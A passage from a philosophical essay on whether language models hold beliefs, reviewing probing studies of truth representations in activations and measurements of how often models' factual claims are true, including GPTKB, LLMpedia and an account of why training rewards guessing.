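In 2021, Nora Kassner and colleagues built BeliefBank, a system that checks a model's answers for contradictions. They asked Macaw, a question-answering model, many yes-or-no questions about animals and plants, and saved its answers outside the model, each with a degree of confidence. They also supplied rules, such as that birds have wings. A separate program then looked for the set of answers that conflicted least with the rules and the model's original confidence.

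Suppose the model answers that a swallow is a bird, with confidence 0.9, and that a swallow has no wings, with confidence 0.55. If the penalty for breaking the rule that birds have wings is 0.8, the program can keep both answers for a penalty of 0.8, reverse the first for 0.9, or reverse the second for 0.55. It picks the smallest penalty, so the system's answer becomes that swallows have wings. BeliefBank could also ask the model a question again with relevant saved answers in the prompt, such as that a swallow is a bird.

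Both techniques made the system's answers more accurate and more consistent than the model's own. The system labels each saved answer true or false, and anyone can change one answer without changing the others. Kassner and colleagues could not simply read such labels or separate answers off Macaw's weights. The store is a real advantage because a program can find a contradiction between two saved answers much more easily than between two tendencies in the same set of weights.

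However, the store alone did not make the system consistent. People wrote the rules, and a program enforced them. Without that program, BeliefBank would have kept Macaw's contradictory answers. If Macaw had been confidently wrong about several related things, the program might have changed a true answer to a false one to make it consistent with the others.

Macaw's own answers can also differ from those in the store. After the program corrects the entry about wings, the system answers that swallows have wings, but Macaw can still answer that they don't when asked directly, because its weights haven't changed. If belief requires a discrete store, then presumably the whole system believes that swallows have wings and Macaw believes nothing. Someone who judges belief by behaviour has less reason to treat the two so differently, because Macaw had many of the same dispositions before anyone recorded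 its answers, and the list and the program that checks it made them more consistent.

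## Experiments that read truth from a model's activations

A probe reads a model's activations and, unlike an edit, leaves its weights unchanged. This makes it the natural tool for finding out whether a language model has a common mark for everything it accepts as true, as Ramsey and colleagues' Network A did. Such a mark would separate what the model accepts from what it doesn't, somewhat like a wall of the belief box, but it would not be a discrete store.

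### The Othello network

Probes have worked well on things that are easier to define than belief. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2023 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. The training text contained only lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no rules or description of the board. The trained network, Othello-GPT, gave high probability to legal moves. It can't have memorised every possible game, because there are far too many. When the researchers left out of its training every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the network played equally well from that opening.

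To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers saved its activations for many lists of moves. They trained probes to predict from the activations alone whether each square was black, white or blank. On activations not used in training, the probes misclassified only 1.7 per cent of squares.

The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. For example, if there are only two activations and the weights are 2 and −1, activations of (3, 1) give a total of 5, or a probability of about 0.99, and activations of (0, 4) give −4, or about 0.02. A linear probe works only if the two kinds of case lie towards opposite ends of a single direction in the space of activations. Li and colleagues used a more complicated probe, but Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear one was enough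 if it was trained to distinguish "my disc" from "my opponent's disc" instead of black from white. So a probe can miss something the network represents if the researchers look for it under the wrong description.

A low error rate doesn't prove that the network uses what the probe reads. The activations might only record the list of moves, and the probe might have learned enough Othello to work out the board from that list. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the activations to represent a different board, and the network's moves changed to match. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. Later analysis suggests that the network gets from the board to its next move by thousands of narrow rules, not a few general principles. This makes its play look less like reasoning, but the network still needs the board to apply the rules.

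Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to read the locations of real places and the dates of events from the activations of Meta's Llama 2 models. This is some evidence that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are more like a map than a list of sentences.

### Two early methods for finding truth

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) examined two attempts to do the same for truth. In one, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, about half of them true, such as "Scandium has the atomic number of 21" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat." They ran each statement through a Meta model with 6.7 billion weights. They saved the activations for the statement's last token, because information in these models flows only forwards and the earlier tokens' activations can't reflect the whole sentence. They then trained a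 small neural network on the saved activations to output a number near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones.

Azaria and Mitchell trained the probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, to check that it had not just learned about animals or cities. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and a seventh set of statements. Their probes were right between 69 and 97 per cent of the time, depending on the subject and the layer.

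This method is supervised, meaning that someone has to label each statement true or false. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels in 2022. They used pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and trained a probe to give the two statements probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ that fit together. For each pair, training tries to minimise

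loss = (1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + (the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1, and this term grows as they depart from that. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 every time. The second term, the confidence loss, prevents this by requiring one of the probabilities to be close to 0. Here are some examples:

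| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The third and fourth rows show why we can't treat the probe's output as the model's credence. Even if the model were only slightly inclined to think the earth round, training would push the probe towards 0.99 and 0.01. The loss would also be the same if the probe swapped the two numbers, so it doesn't determine whether a high output means "true" or "false". If a probe is wrong more than half the time, we can reverse its answers, so its accuracy can't fall below 50 per cent.

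The probes that Burns and colleagues trained were often more than 80 per cent accurate. They were also slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, which suggested that a model might sometimes represent a statement as true while outputting that it is false. But accuracy was just 62.1 per cent for GPT-J, the only model tested of the type that most chatbots now use.

### What the early probes had found

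Azaria and Mitchell's statements included almost no negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann added some, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." These are their results for the fourth-last layer of LLaMA 30b:

| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Companies | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |

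About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. The probes scored lower. The extra training included the original version of every test statement, along with negated statements on the other subject. A probe that could detect whether the model accepts "The earth orbits the sun" should have scored well after that training.

The unsupervised probes did no better. Their loss was very low, but their accuracy was 50 to 57 per cent. At the fourth-last layer, the average output was 0.990 for statements without a negation and 0.012 for statements with one. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies both terms of the loss almost perfectly. Burns and colleagues had foreseen this and adjusted the activations to hide which statements were negated, but the same adjustment didn't work here.

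Levinstein and Herrmann expected better training data to fix some of these failures, but they thought the deeper problem was that a probe may learn a property that only accompanies truth in its training data. An image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand may learn to recognise grass and sand instead of the animals. Researchers can label a statement only if its truth is clear and settled, which rules out "France is hexagonal" and most claims in economics. The true statements that remain are nearly all easy to check online, widely believed and found in textbooks, so a probe that detected whether a statement is widely believed would do very well on them.

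Training without labels avoids that restriction, but consistency can't single out truth either. A probe for "true and widely believed" can satisfy the consistency term as well as a probe for truth, because the probability that a statement is true and widely believed, plus the probability that it is false or not widely believed, is always 1. The same holds for any other property in place of "widely believed".

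The models in these older experiments were weak by current standards. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reviews later work. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that sufficiently large models have a clearer linear representation of truth, which carries over between sets of statements. Bürger and colleagues concluded that there are two directions in a model's activations, a general one for truth and another that depends on whether the statement contains a negation.

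A toy example shows how two directions could produce the earlier failures. Give each statement two numbers, the first for general truth and the second for the direction that depends on negation:

- true, no negation: (1, 1)
- false, no negation: (−1, −1)
- true, negated: (1, −1)
- false, negated: (−1, 1)

A probe trained only on statements without negation might add the two numbers, which separates true from false perfectly for those statements. For negated statements the sum is always 0, so the probe would do no better than chance. If it gave more weight to the second number, it would do worse than chance on negated statements, labeling the true ones false and the false ones true. On this explanation, the model did have a general representation of truth, but using it alone would not have improved the probe's accuracy on the training statements.

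*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) extends the tests to statements joined by "and" or "or", using probes trained only on simple statements. It counts a probe as successful if the probe ranks true statements above false ones more often than chance, which is a weak standard for a probe meant to read beliefs.

### Four standards

Two years after their criticism, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for what a better probe would have to find (*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, 2025). A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

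The first is accuracy. The decoded representation should mostly agree with the facts on subjects where we would expect the model to be right. Researchers can test this by scoring it on plain, settled statements that were very probably in the training data, such as statements about which country a city is in.

Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to fit together. If the probe finds that the model accepts "The cup is to the right of the dog", it should also find that the model accepts "The dog is to the left of the cup" and rejects "The cup is not to the right of the dog." The probe should work for "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" as well as for each half. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent representation shouldn't mark both "even" and "odd" as true.

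Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across different subjects. To test it, a researcher can train a probe on statements about cities and apply it unchanged to statements about plants or numbers. Of the standards, this one comes closest to requiring a single mark shared by all the statements a model accepts. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it mainly as a practical requirement. They grant that a model that tracked truth in one way for cities and in another for numbers would still have beliefs in some sense, though no single representation of them.

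The last standard is use, which requires that the model itself use the information researchers read from its activations. They illustrate this with someone who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle invests according to his own predictions. To test for use, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true, and shifted its activations from the "true" end of the direction towards the "false" end. If the model then becomes more likely to answer "False", it was probably using that direction.

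It is harder to test whether a model uses a representation of truth than whether it uses one of a board game, because a belief's effects depend on context. For example, an honest speaker and a liar both do better with true beliefs, but they say opposite things.

### Is "mostly true" built into the test?

Herrmann and Levinstein connect the accuracy standard to the principle of charity. Davidson's interpreter starts with rabbits and rain rather than monetary policy, and the researcher likewise starts with statements the model could hardly have got wrong. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training text, which is closer to David Lewis's version of charity. They chose truth because it is easier to check, and because true beliefs would help explain why the model performs so well.

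This makes "mostly true" partly a matter of definition. Suppose a researcher tries many directions in the activations and keeps the one that agrees with an encyclopedia on 95 per cent of her test statements. She can't conclude that 95 per cent of the model's beliefs about them are true, because she chose the direction for its agreement with the encyclopedia. If it had agreed on only 5 per cent, she would have decided that she was reading it backwards.

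But the definition doesn't fully settle whether a model's beliefs are mostly true. The search can fail, because there may be no representation that works for negated and reworded statements as well as simple ones. And a probe chosen for its accuracy about cities could still show that most of what the model accepts about medicine is false, just as a thermometer calibrated in melting ice and boiling water can still be used to measure an unknown temperature.

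A surprising probe reading is hard to interpret. If the probe indicates that the model accepts a popular medical myth, either the model has a false belief or the probe is detecting which claims are widely believed instead of which ones the model accepts. The museum visitor's interpreter also had to decide between a false belief and a misunderstanding, and she had to ask more questions. The researcher could test the probe on unpopular truths and check whether the model relies on the myth when it gives advice.

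The accuracy standard is also unfair to a model trained entirely on consistent falsehoods, which would fail it however sensibly it used them. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that reasonableness might be the better standard for models trained on specially made text. They treat accuracy as a good place to start looking for beliefs, whereas Davidson thought that being mostly right was part of having beliefs at all.

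### The standards applied in 2026

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four standards. The "heads" are attention heads, the parallel parts that make up the attention mechanism in each layer. They trained linear probes on the outputs of single heads, and also on the running list of numbers that each layer adds to. Their results differed by standard:

| Standard | What they examined | Result |
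|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether probes tell true statements from false ones | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | Calibrated probes, and probes tested across datasets | Moderate |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on diverse data | Consistent direction across subjects |
| Use | Changing activations along the probe's direction | Reliable changes in behaviour |

The results were especially encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief. One of these is minimal functionalism, roughly the view that a state is a belief if it plays enough of the role of a belief.

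This is a much better result than the probes of 2023 achieved. The finding about use is particularly important because it means the probes weren't just picking up information the model doesn't use. The finding about uniformity is a little weaker than it sounds, because a probe trained on many subjects can learn whatever they have in common. It would be more impressive if a probe trained only on cities also worked for plants.

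I would expect coherence to be the hardest standard to meet by accident, and "moderate" is therefore the result that matters most.

If a representation classifies one wording of a proposition as true and another as false, it seems to track sentences rather than the propositions they express. ROME's edits had the same sensitivity to wording.

### How stable the directions are

Other recent work suggests that rewording is a problem. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested four families of models with two kinds of probe and a method that uses the models' own output probabilities. It rephrased statements without changing their meaning, so that they looked less and less like the models' training text. True and false statements became harder to tell apart as this resemblance decreased.

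*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) looked for an "honesty" direction in models trained to give wrong answers. It measured probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was at least 0.9997 with the original wording of the questions, but fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five models when the questions were paraphrased. This shows that a nearly perfect score can depend on how the questions are worded, though the result may not apply to truth directions in ordinary models, since these models had unusual training.

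Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that a probe's output for a sentence also depends on related sentences that come before it. This isn't a fault in itself, because someone who has just read that a shop has closed down should stop believing that it opens at nine.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report a result from Gemma 3, a Google model, that is harder to explain away. They gave the model yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", each followed by "Yes" in one run and "No" in another, and trained a linear probe to tell the correct answers from the incorrect ones. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one, then added up the differences. A positive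 total means the probe scores right answers higher on average, and a negative total means it scores wrong answers higher.

They first told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of each real answer. After a couple of examples, the total became negative. The probe apparently tracked something closer to "the answer expected here" than to truth. The researchers then included opposite-day examples in the training data for a new probe, which forced it to use a direction that stayed the same whichever answer the model was supposed to give.

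Even this direction didn't give stable readings in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it talked about chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. The probe's readings for general science questions barely changed, but its readings for questions about the conversation's topic reversed. The reversal happened even when the researchers pasted in a conversation that another model had written. When the text was an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth. A science-fiction story had a much weaker effect when the prompt clearly presented it as a story.

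These shifts don't look like ordinary changes of mind, because people don't usually change their minds each time the other side speaks. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations may change as the model plays a role that the conversation calls for. They also found that pushing the activations along one direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. So even if a test shows that the model uses a representation in a short prompt, the result may not hold later in a conversation.

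The general science questions are some evidence on the other side, since the model's representation of them held up while it was playing a god. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern. It changed which statements counted as true, for instance by adding fictional ones, and fewer of the earlier judgements of truth changed when the content was more familiar. If a model has beliefs, the best candidates may therefore be about ordinary, familiar things, which is also where Davidson's interpreter would start.

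Herrmann and Levinstein left stability over time out of their four standards because they thought it was too early to say what to require. A representation could therefore meet all four in a fresh conversation and reverse a few turns later.

### Whether probes need evidence from behaviour

Friedman and Duede think this kind of problem affects the whole approach, including the programme that Chalmers calls propositional interpretability. Their main example is Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. To accept a proposition is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For the length of a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent and plan everything she says in court around it, while having no idea whether it is true.

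An acceptance could pass all four standards, since it can be accurate, fit with other acceptances, occur on any subject and guide what someone does. A belief differs from an acceptance because it responds to evidence and stays the same when only the practical situation changes, so we have to observe a system in many situations to tell which it has. We also have to do this to detect fragmentation, because a probe trained in one context won't reveal that a model holds different beliefs in different contexts.

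Friedman and Duede compare this to research on weakly electric fish, an example from a 2017 article by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues. Scientists had studied how the fish's nervous system responds to electrical signals applied to the whole body. They did not realise until they watched the fish hunt that such signals mostly come from other fish, and that prey produce much more localised ones. When they applied localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

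The representationalist can reply that behaviour is a poor guide to what a language model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that we can offer a person a dollar for betting correctly, but a model can't receive the money and may not want it. A prompt meant to elicit the model's real beliefs is just more text for it to respond to. But researchers can inspect and alter every activation in a model, which nobody can do with a person's brain. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the question is easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, and will become clearer as researchers learn what a model's internal states do.

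In 2025, researchers traced the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, takes to produce particular answers. They found that it combines separately stored facts to answer questions that need more than one step, and that it uses some of the same internal features for a concept in English, French and Chinese. This is closer to the evidence a representationalist needs than finding a truth direction is, because it shows how a fact contributes to a conclusion. It also suggests that some of the model's representations are less tied to particular words than the early editing experiments implied.

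The two sides are closer than they appear. The use standard requires a representation to affect what the model does, and Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether internal states that don't guide behaviour stably across prompts could be beliefs. Friedman and Duede claim only that probes can't establish what a model believes on their own. That seems right, but researchers can use probes in the same situations as behavioural tests. On opposite day, a model that says sound travels through a vacuum behaves just like one that believes it, yet the second probe of Lampinen and colleagues could still distinguish the correct answer from the one the model was supposed to give. Researchers could look for the difference between belief and acceptance in a similar way, by keeping the evidence for a claim fixed, raising the stakes of being wrong about it, and checking whether the probe's reading and the model's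 choices change together.

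## Measurements of how often models are right

A language model's beliefs are "mostly" true if a large share of some set of them is true. We could test this by asking the model a thousand questions and checking whether it gets more than half of them right, but the result would depend on which set of beliefs we chose.

Suppose a model is right about 95 per cent of everyday propositions (ice is cold), 60 per cent of obscure ones (where a minor painter was born) and 30 per cent of those that someone picked because models tend to get them wrong. Here are its scores on three tests with different mixes of questions:

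| Test | Everyday | Obscure | Picked because models fail | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 8% | 2% | 90.9% |
| B | one third | one third | one third | 61.7% |
| C | 10% | 30% | 60% | 45.5% |

The score on test C is 0.1 × 95 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.6 × 30 = 45.5. The same model is mostly right on tests A and B and mostly wrong on test C. Published tests tend to resemble C, because a test that every model passes is no use for comparing them.

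Counting everything the model believes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model wrongly believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Italy. There are about 195 countries, so it also tacitly believes that the tower is not in Peru, not in Chad, and so on for all 194 countries other than Italy. Only two of these 195 beliefs are false, namely that the tower is in Italy and that it is not in France. By this count, a model could put every building in the wrong country and still have beliefs about their locations that are 99 per cent true.

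Measuring how often a model is right would make more sense if we left out beliefs that follow trivially from others, but then we would need a list of the rest. For an agent that keeps its beliefs in a text file, we could count the lines. A model without a discrete store has no such list, so researchers have to choose the questions or use whatever statements the model generates.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

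A plain accuracy score treats "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, even though a model that gives this response has not said anything false. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports 70.2 per cent correct on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, and 70.8 per cent on another set, AA-Omniscience. Neither figure shows how many of the remaining responses were false.

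A third test, which counted wrong and "unsure" answers separately, used questions in 12 languages, based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when the test's designers collected them. Mythos Preview was wrong 12.1 per cent of the time and "unsure" 55.2 per cent of the time, which leaves about 33 per cent for correct answers. But about 73 per cent of the answers it committed to were right, and that figure is closer to a measure of how often its beliefs are true.

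The most accurate model does not always give the fewest wrong answers. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy of any model tested on AA-Omniscience, but came 15th on a measure of how well models avoid giving wrong answers when they could have admitted ignorance. Anthropic reports that a later model, Mythos 5.1, declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. This alone is not a good reason to think that Mythos 5.1 has acquired many new beliefs, true and false, since it may just have a greater tendency to answer.

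Search tools raise scores, as figures collected by R&D World (2026) show for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% |

The first column better reflects what the models already believed, since a model that has just read the answer on a web page is more like someone consulting a book. But even the first column is a poor measure of what share of a model's beliefs are false, because many of the questions require long reasoning, and most people would score close to zero without having mostly false beliefs.

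### Asking a model for everything it knows

Any fixed set of questions tests only what its designers thought to ask. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, got around this by taking topics from the model's own answers. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to list all the facts it could about Vannevar Bush, an American engineer. The model answered in triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Nelson Mandela, award, Nobel Peace Prize). The researchers then asked about everything named in the answers, such as Bush's university, and continued this way for ten rounds. They called the resulting collection of triples GPTKB.

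The group has since repeated this with stronger models. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1, and *Mining the Mind* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) analysed the output. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) used GPT-5.1 for GPTKB 2.0, the newest version.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
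|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Subjects and other named things | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost of running the model | $3,500 | $14,000 | $6,992 |
| Share of sampled triples found true | 31% | 75% | 94.5% |

A hundred million triples are too many to check, so these percentages come from samples that people or other models compared with search results. For GPT-4o-mini, 7 per cent of the sample was false and 61 per cent was "plausible", meaning that the search results fitted the claim but didn't state it. For GPT-5.1, people checked 200 triples and found 2 per cent false, while a model checked 1,000 and found 92.8 per cent true and 0.5 per cent false.

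The rise from 31 to 94.5 per cent probably overstates how much models have improved, because the methods changed too. In an earlier trial of GPT-5.1, people judged another 200 triples without seeing a description of the subject, and found only 83.5 per cent true. Without a description, it can be hard to tell whether a claim about "Munich" concerns the city or the 2005 film, and so whether it is true. But some of the improvement is real. When the first study compared models on samples of about 20,000 subjects each, checkers could verify 38 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's triples and 78 per cent of the larger GPT-4o's.

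The Munich problem also affects how many beliefs there are to count. When the researchers treated each name as a separate thing, they counted 365 members of the eurozone. Many of these were the same countries under different names, so the model had not necessarily made hundreds of mistakes about the euro. After a model decided which names referred to the same thing, the count fell to 30. The real number of countries was 21, and the excess came partly from counting some countries and their governments separately.

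We can't simply ask the model for totals either. When Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it knew of more men or more women, it said men, whereas GPT-4.1's triples include 1.16 women for every man. They count ChatGPT's answer as false, but only about 22 per cent of the people in the collection have a stated gender, and men might outnumber women among the rest.

To measure consistency, the first study asked GPT-4o-mini for facts about Vannevar Bush 100 times. About half the runs produced around 21 triples each, and most of the others around 38. Pairs of runs in the first group shared about two thirds of their triples on average, counting only exact matches. The model also gave the Elbe's length as 1,094 km under three versions of the river's name and 1,091 km under two others.

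The result for marriage was more striking. If Ann is Bob's spouse, Bob is Ann's, yet of 318,000 triples naming a spouse, only 8,000 had a matching triple in the other direction. Most of the missing triples are omissions rather than contradictions, so this may not be the huge case of the reversal curse that it resembles. When asked about Bob, the model may have listed ten other facts or returned nothing at all. Testing whether it would deny that Bob is married to Ann would require asking it directly.

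### How much a model volunteers

Letting the model choose what to say avoids the designers' bias but introduces another, because a cautious model will state only what it is most confident about. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) measured the precision and recall of 20 models in September and October 2026. They asked each model for everything it knew about 500 randomly chosen Wikipedia subjects, and compared each answer with the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web documents. Precision is the share of the model's claims that these sources supported, and recall is the share of facts in the sources that the model mentioned.

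| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 34.9% |

The smallest of the OpenAI models had the best precision, mainly because it made so few claims. Raising the setting for how much Claude Opus 4.6 reasons before answering increased its recall from 17.2 to 30.6 per cent and lowered its precision from 85.3 to 76.9 per cent. At the low setting it returned nothing for 90 of the 500 subjects, compared with 15 at the high setting. The weights did not change, so the share of the model's claims that are true depends partly on how readily it makes them.

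These precision figures also slightly understate how often the models are right. The judge, another language model, found support for only 91.5 per cent of facts taken from Wikipedia itself, so a claim it marks as unsupported is not always false.

But models do make up facts. Giordano and Razniewski also asked about 100 things that don't exist, such as the Valdora Strait and the Milan Flying Public Transport System. The instructions told the models to return an empty list if they didn't know the subject. GPT-5.4 still invented facts for 22 of the 100, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

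### An encyclopedia written from memory

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) applied the same idea to whole articles. GPT-5-mini wrote roughly a million encyclopedia articles without access to sources, starting again from Vannevar Bush and following the links in each article to new subjects. Two other models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, wrote roughly 120,000 each. Another model then split a sample of the articles into individual claims and compared each claim with Wikipedia.

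In a random sample of 1,000 articles written by GPT-5-mini, 567 were on subjects that Wikipedia covers. Wikipedia supported 68.4 per cent of the claims in those 567 articles, contradicted 1.2 per cent and did not settle the other 30.5 per cent. If we trust Wikipedia and the model that did the checking, most of these claims were true, with the exact share between 68.4 and 98.9 per cent depending on how many of the unsettled claims are true.

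The range gets wider for subjects further from the starting point, Vannevar Bush. Wikipedia supported 94 per cent of the claims about subjects one link away and left 4 per cent unsettled. Six links away, it supported 56 per cent and left 43 per cent unsettled. It contradicted no more than 2 per cent at any distance. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects, and that there is just less evidence to check its claims against.

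That doesn't follow, because sources rarely contradict false claims about obscure subjects. If a model makes up a claim that a minor painter kept bees, an encyclopedia is unlikely to say that the painter didn't. So we would expect the share of contradicted claims to stay low whether the model knows a lot about minor painters or makes most of it up. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, a companion paper about the website, accept that the evidence doesn't show which is true. They also give an example that favours the model. Wikipedia supported four of ten claims about the annual meeting of a society for computational linguistics and left six unsettled, but other websites supported five of those six.

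### Two birthdays for Donald Davidson

GPT-5-mini wrote two LLMpedia articles about the philosopher behind the principle of charity, because the system treated "Donald Davidson" and "Donald Davidson (philosopher)" as different subjects. *Donald Davidson* gives his birth date as 6 March 1917, which matches standard biographies, but *Donald Davidson (philosopher)* gives it as 6 August 1917.

Both articles state that Davidson was born in Springfield, Massachusetts, and died on 30 August 2003, and both credit him with radical interpretation. Their accounts of his career differ. The first has him teaching at Johns Hopkins, Princeton and Berkeley, and the second gives him long-term posts at Harvard and Berkeley. Each article also treats one person as two. The first lists "W. V. O. Quine" and "Willard Van Orman Quine" as separate influences, and the second has Davidson debating both "Elizabeth Anscombe"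 and "G. E. M. Anscombe".

Random sampling doesn't explain the two birthdays, because Saeed and Razniewski set the model to always pick the most likely token. The different titles, and perhaps the different outlines the model wrote under them, were enough to change the month. GPT-5-mini probably believes that Davidson was born in 1917, since it gave that year both times. It could hold two contradictory beliefs about the month and use one or the other depending on the title. Or it could favour March only slightly, so that a small change in the prompt makes it answer August. An interpreter would need to ask in many more ways to find out. If the answers ranged over all twelve months, as those of the museum's chatbot C ranged over the floors, she should conclude that the model has no belief about the month.

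### Why training encourages guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that training and testing reward language models for guessing. Birthdays are one of their central examples.

During pretraining, a model can learn spelling from patterns, but no pattern connects people's names to their birthdays. It has to memorise each birthday, which is hard if the date appears only once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues use this to derive a rough lower limit on the error rate. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The model still produces a date when it hasn't memorised the right one, because a date usually follows "was born on".

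The second part explains why posttraining doesn't remove the problem. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has no information about someone's birthday, guessing a day earns it 1/365 of a point on average, while answering "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who choose the models with the best scores will therefore tend to choose models that guess.

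Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers on tests and telling the model the size of the penalty. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and no answer earns 0, a model with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3 points from answering. This is above zero only if *p* is more than 0.75, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above that level.

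This explains errors like the second Davidson birthday well. It also fits the finding that models differ widely in how often they decline to answer, since developers can reward caution more or less. It doesn't explain every false statement, because a model can also be wrong where the training text is clear and consistent.

### Whether confidence tracks accuracy

A model that guesses might still register that it is guessing. If so, its confidence should be lower when it is more likely to be wrong. Researchers call a model calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80 per cent of the answers a calibrated model gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct.

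In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI found that the probabilities the base model gave to the options in a multiple-choice test were very well calibrated, but that posttraining made the calibration worse. Katherine Tian and colleagues found in the same year that the confidence posttrained models stated in words was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. These results are from old models, but they suggest that a model can have a good deal of information about its own reliability that doesn't show in a plain answer.

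Smolin and Wilder found that a model's stated probabilities are fairly good indicators of its underlying credences. This does not show that those credences are well calibrated. A model could accurately report badly calibrated credences, just as an overconfident person can honestly say how confident they are.

Suppose a model counts as believing a proposition when its credence is above 0.5. If the model is calibrated over a set of propositions, then by definition more than half of the ones it believes are true. This gives a version of Davidson's conclusion that beliefs are mostly true, without his argument about interpretation. But it holds only for sets on which the model is calibrated, and someone can always find a set on which it isn't by picking questions that models answer confidently and wrongly.

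### Which errors are false beliefs

A wrong answer might be a guess, a common misconception, an attempt to agree with the user or part of a role, and only some of these involve a false belief.

A wrong guess usually doesn't show that a model has a false belief. If GPT-5-mini had a credence of 0.1 that Davidson was born in August and about 0.08 for each of the other months, "August" would be its best answer, but the model wouldn't believe it. A person who guesses in a pub quiz is in the same position. The guess becomes more like a false belief if the model then relies on it, for instance by using it to work out Davidson's age and defending the result.

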